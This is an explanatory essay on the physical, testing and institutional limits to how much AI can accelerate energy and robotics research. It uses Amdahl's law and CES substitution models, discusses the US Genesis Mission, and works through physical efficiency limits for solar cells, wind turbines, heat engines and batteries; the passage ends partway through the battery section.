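# Physical and hardware limits on how far AI can speed up energy and robotics research

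## What is claimed for AI, and what lies between an idea and a working machine?

Energy and robotics research both aim to produce physical objects, such as power plants, batteries and machines that can clear a table. Artificial intelligence (AI) helps with the reading, calculating and designing this work requires, and it has improved at these tasks very quickly. Some AI developers, investors and officials therefore expect fusion power, much better batteries and capable robots within years. Others answer that someone still has to make the new materials, test prototypes until they wear out and build the factories, and that faster thinking only partly shortens those jobs.

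Much of the disagreement turns on what the hopeful claims actually assert, and they assert rather different things.

### The claims

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, expects a "new golden era of discovery" in 10 to 15 years, according to Lichtenberg's *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead* (2026). In Lichtenberg's paraphrase, this era includes new materials that solve the energy crisis through fusion or solar power. In an earlier conversation with the mathematician Hannah Fry, *The future of intelligence*, Hassabis said he would love to make better batteries and a room-temperature superconductor (a material that carries current without loss and needs no cooling), and he thought such things were "on the cards".

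Darío Gil, the US Department of Energy's under secretary for science, told reporters in March 2026 that his goals included commercially viable fusion power plants in the 2030s, according to Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026). For ordinary nuclear reactors, which split atoms instead of fusing them, the department's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* promises "at least 2x schedule acceleration" and a cut of more than half in operating costs, with AI helping to design, license, build and run the plants.

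According to the World Economic Forum's *How AI will help get fusion from lab to grid*, Google also has a financial stake in Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American fusion company. DeepMind and the company announced a partnership in October 2025 to get fusion electricity onto the grid sooner.

The boldest expectations for robotics come from forecasts of an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. Most of these forecasts predict that very fast progress in robotics would soon follow. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* objects that they never specify which problems need solving, and treat "solving robotics" as one more thing a sufficiently clever machine would do.

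### The Genesis Mission

Both official claims come from the Genesis Mission, a US government programme that aims to speed up science with AI. According to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026), executive order 14363 of 24 November 2025 established the programme, and all 17 of the department's national laboratories take part. The programme has 26 "challenges", from fusion to water forecasting, and a shared computing platform. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes the platform as linking supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets.

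The overall goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research and development within a decade. Gil puts the country's spending on research and development at $1 trillion a year, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. This goal could be met without shortening any project. A laboratory that completes twice as many ten-year projects on the same budget has doubled its productivity, though each project still takes ten years. For fusion or batteries, the speed-up that matters is a project's old duration divided by its new duration. The promise about nuclear reactors does amount to a speed-up of this kind, by a factor of at least 2.

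After a year the programme has a working organisation and an early product. The executive order required a demonstration of the platform by the middle of 2026, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*. The department gave one at a summit in July, in the form of a pre-recorded video that ran after several delays. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes what the video showed: a single login through which researchers reach leading AI models, AI agents that run simulations, and the datasets of the national laboratories. In October the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) put the first year's portfolio at 297 projects. Twelve newly chosen ones share $159 million, and in one of them Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build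 a digital twin of SPARC, its demonstration device. (A digital twin is a computer model of one particular machine, kept up to date with that machine's measurements.)

Funding for the Genesis Mission is less settled. Companies have pledged $2.5 billion, mostly as computing time and access to AI models, and about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. But Congress had not passed a 2027 budget for the mission by the end of the mission's first year. Both chambers had turned down a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft proposed about $468 million for Genesis work. Gil told FedScoop that funding is holding the programme back, that preparing old datasets for AI still takes a huge effort, and that upgrading scientific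 instruments is "not yet done". He also rejects reports that his office is diverting other research money to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

These figures count partners, dollars and projects rather than research output, so they cannot yet show whether anything has doubled. IFP's policy analysis *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* urges Congress to require clarity about the programme's concrete goals, which would at least make it possible to tell later.

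### From idea to use

A new machine usually passes through eight steps: theory, simulation, component test, prototype, durability test, qualification, factory and installation. The order is not strict, and a failure at any step can send the designers back several steps. Two examples illustrate the process: a battery cell with a new electrolyte (the material through which charged atoms travel between the two electrodes) and a robot hand with a sense of touch.

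Theory sets the target. For the battery, chemists ask which compounds would let the charged atoms through quickly without reacting with the electrodes. For the robot hand, the target is the human hand, which is still a long way off. An essay in Inference Magazine, drawing on an article in the newsletter Construction Physics, notes that an average man can lift 20 kilograms or more with each hand, while the hand of NASA's robot Robonaut 2 could carry 9 kilograms and the Shadow dexterous hand 4 kilograms. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, while two robot hands the essay cites have 17 and 94 touch sensors. Robonaut 2 went to the space station in 2011, so the comparison is a better guide to where the difficulty lies than to the size of the gap today.

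Simulation software can narrow the choice of electrolytes by estimating how thousands of candidates would behave before anyone makes one. It can also propose where to put the sensors in an artificial skin, given the wiring, the cost and how far the skin must bend.

The component test is the first step that happens outside the computer. Somebody has to synthesise a few grams of the electrolyte and seal it into a coin-sized cell. Inference Magazine surveys a British research programme, run by the funding agency ARIA, in which several parts for better robot hands are at about this stage. One group has a material that conducts electricity in proportion to the force on it, and plans to combine it with strain and temperature sensors into an electronic skin. Another has a rubbery material that contracts like a muscle when current runs through it, but it needs a very high voltage, which the group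 is trying to reduce.

Components start to interfere with one another when they are combined in a prototype. An electrolyte that worked well in a coin cell may behave differently in a full-sized cell, where heat has further to travel. In a robotic hand, the skin has to stretch over moving joints without its wires tearing, and every motor that adds strength also adds weight at the end of the arm.

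The length of a durability test then depends on the product. Suppose a battery must survive 1,000 full cycles, and that a charge and a discharge take three hours each. The test lasts 6,000 hours, or 250 days, whether a person or an AI designed the cell. A laboratory can test a hundred cells side by side, but it still gets no complete results until day 250. Early readings and harsher test conditions can shorten the wait, though their reliability varies a good deal. For the skin of a robot hand, Inference Magazine envisions a month of intense use and considers simulation an imperfect substitute. At ten grips a minute, a month comes to 432,000 grips. If the skin splits in the third week, the designers change it and start another month-long test.

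The next step is qualification, the tests and records that show that a part or material is fit and safe for its intended use. For the battery, this includes crushing, overheating and short-circuiting it to see whether it burns. For a robot hand that will work next to people, tests must show that it cannot trap or crush their fingers.

The next stage is manufacturing, which requires making millions of identical cells rather than one good one. In its document on the Genesis challenges, the Department of Energy calls the gap between discovery and commercially viable products, the so-called valley of death, the biggest challenge in industrial manufacturing. Developing supplies can take as long as setting up the factory. The Department also cites "years-long mineral development timelines", which affect any battery that needs more of a metal than mines now deliver. Finally, workers install the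 cells in cars or grid storage and fit the hands to robots, and someone has to adapt workplaces to those robots.

### Work that stays inside a computer

Of these steps, only theory and simulation can be done entirely on a computer, and by late 2026 AI can do a large share of that work. DeepMind's program AlphaFold has predicted the three-dimensional structures of more than 200 million proteins, and over 3 million researchers use the results. For fusion, DeepMind has a fast simulator of plasma, the hot charged gas in which fusion happens, and AI agents can use it to search through vast numbers of ways to run a reactor. The Genesis platform is now giving ordinary laboratory scientists access to agents that run simulations. In February 2026, Hassabis thought that general AI models had become useful assistants in high-level research.

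Progress is fastest in purely computational work because ideas can also be tested on a computer. As Inference Magazine points out, researchers can test an improved AI researcher entirely in software, whereas an improved method for controlling robots needs trials on real robots, which are slow and expensive. Drug research also needs physical trials. Hassabis believes that simulation can make drug discovery 1,000 times more efficient, but when he said so, the cancer drugs of his company Isomorphic Labs were still in preclinical trials, the stage before tests on patients. Even if AI soon does every purely computational task as well as the best specialist, energy and robotics research will still need coin cell tests, month-long robot gripping trials and factories.

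### Finding, proving, building

The eight steps fall under three questions. Can AI find a promising design? Can anyone show that the design works and keeps working? Can industry build it in quantity at a price people will pay?

Hassabis's remarks about batteries, superconductors and new materials are about finding them. Even if everything he says is true, a new battery could still take a long time to reach shops. The partnership between DeepMind and Commonwealth Fusion Systems is mainly about showing that a design works. SPARC already has a design and a site outside Boston, and the AI is meant to control its magnets and search for good ways to run it. The Department of Energy's promise about nuclear reactors is mostly about building, since fission reactors have supplied electricity for decades and the problems are their schedules and costs. Gil's fusion plants of the 2030s require success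 in all three, and to run "commercially" they must also satisfy a condition on price that no physics experiment can meet.

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion also depend on all three answers for robots, but usually include arguments only for the first. A reader of the Inference Magazine essay made a decent argument in their favor. People learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, the reader commented, so a truly capable AI should manage it too, without years of robotics research first. If so, existing machines could do far more than their present software allows, and the missing training data for robots would matter much less. The argument is strongest for tasks that a human operator can already do through a robot. It is much weaker for tasks that need a stronger hand or a better sense of touch than any robot has, and it doesn't address who would build the robots.

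### Three kinds of limit

In October 2024, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed asking of any task "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" The economist Benjamin Jones opens a paper on AI and research with this passage. Amodei finds it implausible that better-than-human intelligence would add very little, because a large group of very able minds could direct experiments as well as analyse them. But he also expects the effect to vary by field. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive simulator based on his argument, lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve: experiments that take real time, data not yet collected, systems too complex to predict, people who resist or who must be involved, and the laws of physics.

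For energy and robotics, these fall into three kinds of limit. The first is the laws of physics. A battery, for example, cannot release more energy than its chemical reaction provides, no matter who or what designs it. The second is the time that testing and construction take. Most of the missing data belongs here, because someone has to run the experiments that produce it. So does much of the complexity, because a system whose behaviour cannot be predicted has to be physically tested. The third is rules and institutions, such as licences, safety standards, purchasing procedures and budgets.

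Only the laws of physics are permanent limits. A parliament can change a licensing rule, but such rules usually have a purpose, and skipping a battery's fire test does not reduce the risk of fire. The Genesis Mission has also run into institutional limits. Its builders spent months on the single login, which Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge National Laboratory told FedScoop was an administrative challenge as well as a technical one, and its budget still depends on Congress.

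Test and construction times are harder to classify. They depend partly on physics, because concrete needs time to harden and a battery ages at a rate set by its chemistry. But better methods could also remove a great deal of the time, such as that lost to idle equipment, badly chosen experiments and prototypes that a good simulation would have ruled out. Inference Magazine expects very good AI to reduce the rounds of building and testing but not eliminate them, and considers the main question to be how far physics simulations can improve. Even the Department of Energy's plan for an AI platform for fusion relies on physical test stands and irradiation facilities to supply what the models lack. Someone who expects fast progress can accept all of this and still point out that robots might one day run the tests and build the factories, which would shorten these times too.

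## How much faster does research go if only the thinking speeds up?

If AI could do all the reading, calculating and designing in a research project almost instantly, but tests and construction still took as long as they do now, the time saved would depend on how much of the project's time currently goes into thinking.

Call that share f, and let thinking become s times faster. Out of every year the project used to take, thinking took f and everything else took 1 − f. The thinking now takes only f/s, while the rest still takes 1 − f. Dividing the old duration by the new one gives

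speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

As s grows, f/s approaches zero and the speed-up approaches its upper limit, 1/(1 − f). If thinking takes half of a project's time, instant thinking would make the project twice as fast. Thinking ten times faster already gives a speed-up of 1.8, so any further increase in thinking speed would help this project only slightly.

Computer scientists know the formula as Amdahl's law. It dates from 1967 and originally described how much faster a program runs when many processors share part of its work. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) points out that it assumes a fixed split between the part that extra processors speed up and the part that they don't. That assumption is doubtful for research, because people who can think much faster may also decide to run different tests. The formula therefore gives the speedup only for a laboratory that changes nothing else.

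### How much of a science is thinking?

Duraisamy, a turbulence researcher, applies the formula to whole sciences in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025). He sorts the causes of delay in research into five groups: insight; routine work, such as cleaning data; experiments; infrastructure and money; and verification and regulation. AI mainly speeds up the first two. In pure mathematics these may account for 90% of the delay, which would limit the overall speedup to a factor of 10. He puts their share at perhaps 30% in commercial aviation, where people still have to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours, convince regulators and replace very expensive fleets. That limits the speedup to a factor of about 1.4. For drugs and materials he gives no number but says AI might design candidates in hours that then take years to make and test, and he leaves the question open for fusion.

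These shares are guesses, as he says, but they show how differently two fields respond to the same AI. In aviation, thinking ten times faster gives a speed-up of 1.37 and infinitely fast thinking gives 1.43, so the industry would get nearly the whole benefit from the first reasonably good system. In mathematics, thinking ten times faster gives 5.3, a hundred times faster gives 9.2, and further improvement still helps. An error in f also matters much more when f is high. Raising it from 30% to 40% lifts the ceiling from 1.4 to 1.7, while raising it from 90% to 95% doubles the ceiling from 10 to 20.

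Mathematics seems to be moving first. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, describes a public table of the largest known networks in which each point has a limited number of links and any point can reach any other in a limited number of steps. Between January and 7 October 2026, mathematicians replaced records 192 times across 80 of the table's 126 entries. He warns that the records from earlier years are incomplete and that the count doesn't prove AI was the cause. That October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that had been given about 4,000 open problems. Checking these results and absorbing them into the subject is now the slow part. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues more generally that how much AI accelerates a discipline depends on how far the discipline can remove its delays in checking results.

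Biomedical research is closer to energy and robotics, because it needs a laboratory. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, reviewed the literature and concluded that current AI could make research about twice as fast. For future AI, they give upper estimates of 100 times for cognitive tasks and 25 times for physical ones. At those rates, a project that divides its time equally between the two would go 40 times as fast. If the physical tasks stayed at their old speed, it would go just under twice as fast, so nearly all of the 40-fold speed-up depends on the estimate for physical tasks. The eight senior researchers they interviewed thought strong acceleration was plausible for writing, reviewing and publishing papers, but were sceptical about it for designing and running experiments.

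### Twelve rounds of testing

For example, a team developing a new material might need twelve serial experiments, each depending on the result of the last. In every round, the team spends three months thinking about the previous result and designing the next sample, then six months testing it, so the twelve rounds take nine years. Thinking accounts for a third of that time, so the formula gives a maximum speedup of 1.5 times. The table adds one improvement at a time.

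| Improvement, on top of those above | Rounds | Thinking per round | Testing per round | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 3 months | 6 months | 9 years | 1 |
| Thinking takes no time | 12 | 0 | 6 months | 6 years | 1.5 |
| Half as many rounds | 6 | 0 | 6 months | 3 years | 3 |
| Tests half as long | 6 | 0 | 3 months | 18 months | 6 |

Two people who agree completely about how clever AI will be can still differ on whether it will make this project 1.5 or six times faster, because they disagree about how many tests the team needs and how long each must last.

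The credit each improvement gets also depends on the order in which they are made. If the team first halves the number of rounds and the length of each test, while people think at their usual speed, the project takes three years. Instant thinking then cuts it to 18 months, a speedup of 2 times rather than the 1.5 times it gave before those changes, because thinking now takes up half of the shorter project. So f is not a fixed property of a field, and faster thinking becomes more valuable as tests become shorter.

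A single long step at the end, by contrast, lowers the speed-up. Suppose a customer insists on a two-year durability test of the finished material that can't be shortened. The old project then takes eleven years and the new one three and a half, so the speed-up falls from 6 to about 3.1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which is generally optimistic about how much AI could accelerate technology, also allows for fixed delays of a few years between extra research effort and technological progress.

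### What runs short when intelligence is plentiful

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei borrows an idea from economics to ask how much being smarter helps. Economists ask how much an extra worker or machine adds when something else limits production. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Amodei calls the equivalent for AI the "marginal returns to intelligence".

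Amodei's five limits are the speed of the outside world, missing data, complexity, human constraints and the laws of physics. Missing data limits particle physicists, who have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Complexity limits prediction in chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially, so even a vastly better computer can predict only slightly further ahead. His examples of human constraints include nuclear power, which he thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back.

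In the twelve-round project, the speed of the outside world sets the length of each test, while missing data and complexity largely determine how many rounds the team needs. Amodei thinks these limits will hold intelligence back heavily at first, but that over time it increasingly "routes around" most of them, for example through a laboratory method that replaces animal experiments or an instrument that collects the missing data. This would mean fewer rounds and shorter tests, which account for most of the gain in the table. He doesn't say when this will happen, and he considers how fast and in what order it happens to be the key question.

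For biology, he expects powerful AI to deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which is about 10 times faster. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one year, although both mean going at least a hundred times faster. This is because researchers have to repeat experiments a certain number of times, and each repetition takes a certain time. One year leaves room for very few repetitions, however many AI scientists there are, while 5 to 10 years leave room for a fair number, and enormous numbers of AI scientists could pursue different questions in parallel during that time.

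The tenfold estimate doesn't carry over to batteries or robots. Amodei bases it on his view that a small number of discoveries, such as gene editing, drive more than half of the progress in biology. He thinks that small groups of gifted people make these discoveries, that most of them don't depend on one another, and that many could have been made years earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR gene editing since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see what they could do with it. Materials science may have overlooked ideas of this kind too, but a team testing whether a battery cell survives 1,000 cycles already has its idea and is waiting for the result. Amodei mentions energy and robotics among the applications of powerful AI but makes no estimate for either.

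### The measurement nobody has made

DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, supposes that AI is better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly every scientific task that can be done through a computer, and asks what would still slow science down. He argues that the remaining bottlenecks would be choosing which questions are worth testing, getting access to the physical world, working out which claims the evidence supports, and having an institution take responsibility for the decision.

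He raises the objection that AI should also make choosing questions and checking claims easier, since both involve reasoning. He accepts this up to a point, but he thinks reasoning can't supply a measurement that nobody has made. If no one has exposed a certain alloy to a certain kind of radiation at a certain temperature, an AI can analyse every related experiment and still not have that measurement.

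This is true, but an AI may be able to predict a result well enough that nobody needs to measure it. AlphaFold can predict the shapes of proteins that no one has measured because biologists had already measured a great many others, an effort that Duraisamy puts at perhaps 100,000 years of doctoral students' work. An AI can infer a lot from existing measurements when new cases resemble old ones, but it has much less to go on when a material will face conditions that no laboratory has produced. So DeBardeleben's argument gives a good reason to think that some of the twelve rounds will still be needed. It gives no reason to think that all of them will, and he does say that a validated simulation can rule out many candidates before anyone makes them.

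He illustrates this with an imaginary search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations narrow them to 40. The programme chooses six for synthesis, but the available instrument's schedule has room for only two. An AI that proposed ten million compositions would not shorten the timetable. Better simulations would help more, because they would improve the odds that one of the two samples works, making the team less likely to have to wait for the instrument again.

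### How easily can reasoning replace experiments?

The formula with f and s keeps thinking and testing strictly apart. In practice a laboratory can trade one for the other to some extent: a careful calculation saves a test, or a hundred cheap tests save a lot of theorising. Economists measure how easy such a trade is with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It appears in a standard formula called the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

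Y = (a·R^ρ + (1 − a)·E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is research output, R the amount of reasoning, E the amount of experimenting, and a the weight of reasoning. All three amounts start at 1. With equal weights and σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (0.5/R + 0.5/E)

If experiments stay at 1 and reasoning grows without limit, the term 0.5/R approaches zero and Y rises toward 2, so unlimited reasoning only doubles output. With experiments fixed at 1, the formula is the same as the speed-up formula for a project that is half thinking, which makes Amdahl's law a special case of the CES function. When σ is above 1, ρ is positive, and output keeps growing with reasoning even without more experiments. At σ = 1 the formula becomes R^a·E^(1−a), which also has no ceiling, though output grows more slowly than reasoning.

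| σ, with equal weights | Output with 10 times the reasoning | With 100 times | With unlimited reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no ceiling |

The rows are closer together at ten times the reasoning. The choice of σ matters most for forecasts about AI that does hundreds or thousands of times as much thinking as people do now, which are also the forecasts with the most dramatic results.

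*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses σ = 1, which rules out a ceiling by assumption. It gives thinking a weight of 0.7 because about 70% of American spending on research and development (R&D) goes on labour. A hundredfold increase in thinking would then multiply research effort by about 25. The weight may be too high, since a lot of that labour is technicians' work, such as preparing samples and mending equipment. The paper argues in response that AI could also take over some of the work that now counts as non-labour spending.

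Historical data point to a σ below 1. In *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) estimated a σ of 0.7 to 0.8 between researchers' labour and research equipment, using data on American R&D from 1968 to 2019 and measuring output by patent applications. They conclude that the equipment needed to find ideas has become scarce, not that ideas themselves have become harder to find. *The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth*, a working paper from the US Census Bureau, attributes at least 77% of the growth in ideas since the early 1960s to inputs other than labour.

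A σ of 0.7 to 0.8 implies a ceiling on research output, but not necessarily a low one. The ceiling is between 5 and 16 times today's output with equal weights, and between about 17 and 120 times with a weight of 0.7 on thinking. The estimates of σ also don't separate reasoning from experiments, because researchers' labour includes work with their hands and their equipment includes computers. In addition, an invention can reach a patent application long before it becomes a working power plant.

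### The evidence from AI research

The most direct attempt to estimate σ for a field that AI might transform is a study of AI research itself. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) asked whether AI systems could improve AI very quickly without extra computer chips. Experiments in this field mostly consist of training models, so they depend on computing power as other fields' experiments depend on laboratories. Whitfill and Wu gathered data on staff, wages and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, covering 27 firm-years. The more easily a firm can replace staff with computing, the more it will do so when wages rise relative to the price of computing, so the size of this shift gives an estimate of σ.

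The basic version of the estimate gives a σ of 2.58, which means there is no ceiling on how much additional reasoning alone can speed up research. The second version gives −0.10. The formula doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and if σ is zero, additional reasoning is useless unless experiments increase along with it.

The two versions use the same firms and years but define an experiment differently. The basic version counts raw computing power. This became much cheaper relative to wages, and firms bought far more of it per employee, which suggests that it substitutes easily for researchers. The second version counts experiments on models nearly as large as the firm's best one. Because the best models grew so quickly, the price of these experiments rose faster than wages, yet firms kept paying it, which suggests the opposite. So the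 answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small models or have to try their ideas at full size.

The data don't show which version is right. The firms' yearly research computing was not available, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always one third of the computing that went into training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The basic version is not very stable either, since its σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing differently. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but a σ of 0.89 implies a ceiling and 2.58 does not.

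Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They also cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%, which is hard to reconcile with the one-third assumption. A wrong ratio would not matter, though, if it were equally wrong every year. They would like AI companies to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and measure how much each team achieves. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

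Even a reliable σ for AI research would be of little use for predicting hardware research. A company with enough money can rent ten times the computing power tomorrow, but no amount of money can fit a year of battery ageing into a week. AI researchers may be able to learn what they need from much smaller models, while results from coin cells don't always carry over to full-sized cells. σ also compares only amounts of work, not the order in which it has to happen. A laboratory that doubles its test stands doubles E, but experiments that must run one after another still take as long as before.

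### Can fast thinkers get round the tests?

AI can choose tests better. Amodei mentions in a footnote that AI could learn more from a first round of experiments, so the second can focus on the key questions. This helps even when experiments have to run one after another, because it reduces the number of rounds. DeBardeleben proposes that a team requesting instrument time should explain how either result would change its plan. If the team would do the same thing next either way, it can skip the test.

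Skipping the wrong round can lose much of the time saved. If the team in the example, with instant thinking, leaves out six of its twelve rounds, it saves three years. But if one of the skipped tests would have revealed a flaw, and the team has to repeat three rounds when it discovers the flaw later, it loses 18 months, half of the saving. DeBardeleben worries about a related problem, in which an AI ranks all its proposals using the same mistaken assumption and then fills every available instrument with experiments that refine it. He would reserve some capacity for experiments that could prove the whole programme wrong. Finding out how many rounds AI can save will require evidence from laboratories.

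Running tests in parallel helps more when it works. If the twelve tests were independent, the team could start them all on the same day and finish in six months. Serial experiments can't be run this way because each depends on the one before. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe an automated chemistry system that handles 16 samples at once and ran 688 experiments in eight days, around 40 times faster than people, who would need about half a day for each. If those experiments had been serial, the system could have used only one of its 16 places at a time, and its advantage would have fallen to roughly 2.7 times. In that situation, extra capacity, even thousands of laboratories built by robots, would allow more projects but wouldn't shorten a six-month test. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses Gustafson's law, a counterpart to Amdahl's, to make the same distinction between tackling more problems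 in the same time and finishing any one of them sooner.

A team can partly avoid the wait by starting the next test before the result of the current one is known. Suppose the current test has ten plausible results, each calling for a different follow-up. By running all ten follow-ups alongside it, the team completes two rounds in six months using 11 tests. Running three rounds at once requires 111 tests, and running all twelve would require 111 billion. Better reasoning can save time here by reducing the number of follow-ups needed. If AI narrows the plausible results from ten to three, two rounds at once take only 4 tests and three rounds take 13. A well-equipped team could then finish the twelve rounds in three years with 24 tests, running two rounds at a time. This approach fails when a result turns up that nobody had listed, or when the next test needs the physical product of the last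 one, such as a cell that has already aged for six months.

New instruments can shorten the tests themselves, which also helps with experiments that must run one after another. Some of the gain comes from better organisation. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* describes physical experiments that AI systems could order as a service, much as programmers now rent computing power. This might remove much of the waiting before and after a test. DeBardeleben expects such automation to work best where samples and procedures are standardised, and to help less in fields that depend on large facilities or unique observations.

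Larger gains need an instrument that doesn't exist yet, for example a sensor that detects in three months the damage that now takes six to appear. If developing the sensor takes two years and the team waits for it, twelve rounds with instant thinking take five years instead of six. Six rounds take three and a half years instead of three, so waiting makes the shorter project slower. A sensible team with twelve rounds to do would complete four with the old tests while the sensor was being developed and the remaining eight with the sensor, finishing after four years.

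Researchers also have to validate the sensor by showing that its reading after three months predicts the sample's condition after six. That takes at least one full six-month test. For a component meant to last twenty years, a complete comparison would take twenty years.

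## How close are energy technologies to the limits set by physics?

Even if tests took no time, a research team could only improve a device as far as the laws of physics allow. Scientists can calculate that limit for solar cells, wind turbines, heat engines and batteries, so anyone can check how much these designs could still improve.

### Solar cells

A solar cell uses a semiconductor, a material in which light can free electrons to carry a current. Every semiconductor has a band gap, the minimum energy a photon (a particle of light) needs to free an electron. Photons with less energy than this produce no current. A photon with more energy still frees only one electron, and the surplus turns into heat. A silicon cell loses about 19% of the energy in sunlight to photons below the band gap and about 33% to surplus heat, which leaves 48%. Some freed electrons then fall back and emit light,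 a loss no cell can entirely avoid because any material that absorbs light also emits it.

William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated in 1961 that these losses leave at most 30% of the energy in sunlight as electricity. Later calculations with a measured solar spectrum put this Shockley–Queisser limit at 33.7%, for an ideal material with a band gap of 1.34 electronvolts (*Photo-physics of Hybrid Metal Halide Perovskite Semiconductor Thin Films*, 2023). Silicon's band gap is a little too small, and silicon also unavoidably loses energy when an electron that falls back passes its energy to another electron instead of emitting light. *Perovskite/silicon tandem solar cells* (2020) therefore uses a lower limit of 29.4% for silicon.

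Silicon solar cells have almost reached their physical limit. The best large cell converts 28.1% of sunlight, and the best full-sized module (a finished panel of many cells) converts 26.4%, according to pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026). Modules on sale convert around 24%, according to the German solar institute Fraunhofer ISE (2026).

Raising that 24% to 33% would multiply output by about 1.4. Under standard test conditions, sunlight delivers 1,000 watts per square metre, so each square metre would produce 330 watts instead of 240. A tenfold gain would require an efficiency of 240%, which no design tool can achieve because it would mean getting more energy out of the sunlight than it contains.

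Silicon alone can't reach 33%, but a stack of cells can. In a tandem cell, the upper layer has a larger band gap, so it wastes less of the energy of higher-energy photons and lets weaker ones through to the layer below. The Shockley–Queisser limit assumes a single band gap, so it doesn't apply to the stack. pv Europe's *LONGi lifts silicon-perovskite tandem cell efficiency to 35.5 percent* gives a limit of up to 43% for silicon under a layer of perovskite, a type of crystal that can form a thin light-absorbing film. The Chinese manufacturer LONGi reached 35.5% in July 2026. A perfect stack of infinitely many layers would reach about 68% in ordinary sunlight, less than three times the efficiency of today's modules.

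A 33% efficient module is therefore possible, and small ones already exist. Fraunhofer ISE built one that reaches 34.2%, using solar cells that its partner adapted from its own spacecraft cells. Such cells cost far too much for an ordinary roof.

### Wind turbines and heat engines

A wind turbine takes energy from the air by slowing it down. If it stopped the air completely, no more could flow through, and if it barely slowed the air, it would collect almost nothing. The German physicist Albert Betz calculated the best compromise about a century ago. Let x be the wind speed behind the turbine divided by the speed in front of it. Air passes through the rotor at the average of the two speeds, so the turbine collects this share of the wind's energy:

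½ (1 + x)(1 − x²)

The share is largest when x is one third, where it equals 16/27, or 59.3% (the Betz limit). Large turbines collect roughly 45 to 50% at their best wind speed, so perfect blades would yield at most about 1.3 times as much. But the limit applies to each square metre the blades sweep, so engineers can still collect more power by enlarging the area. Doubling the blades' length quadruples that area. A taller tower also reaches faster wind, and wind that is 10% faster carries a third more power.

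Gas, coal and nuclear plants turn heat into electricity, as most designs for fusion plants would. The French engineer Sadi Carnot showed in 1824 that the hottest and coldest temperatures in such an engine limit its efficiency:

maximum efficiency = 1 − T(cold)/T(hot)

The maximum share of heat that an engine can convert to work depends on the temperatures of its heat source and surroundings, measured in kelvin from absolute zero. With surroundings at 15 °C (288 K), a gas turbine that burns its fuel at 1,600 °C (1,873 K) could convert at most 85% of the heat. The best gas plants, which use the turbine's hot exhaust to drive a second, steam-powered turbine, convert about 64%. Most nuclear reactors produce steam at around 300 °C, so they could convert at most 50%, and they actually convert about a third.

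Discovering materials that allowed a reactor to run at 600 °C would raise its Carnot limit from 50% to 67%, though the materials would first have to survive years of heat and radiation. For the gas turbine, an extra 100 °C raises the limit by less than one percentage point.

### Batteries

A battery's energy per kilogram depends on the charge its chemical reaction moves, the voltage, and the weight of the reacting materials. In a lithium–sulfur battery, two lithium atoms react with each sulfur atom and give up two electrons. A kilogram of the two elements in that proportion delivers about 1,170 ampere-hours at roughly 2.2 volts, or about 2,570 watt-hours (Wh). *Structure Matters* (2025) gives a similar value of about 2,500 Wh, and *Modeling and theoretical design of next-generation lithium metal batteries* (2024) gives 2,600 Wh for lithium–sulfur and 3,505 Wh for lithium–oxygen. Kerosene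 jet fuel contains about 12,000 Wh per kilogram, so even a perfect lithium–sulfur battery would hold only about a fifth as much energy for the same weight.

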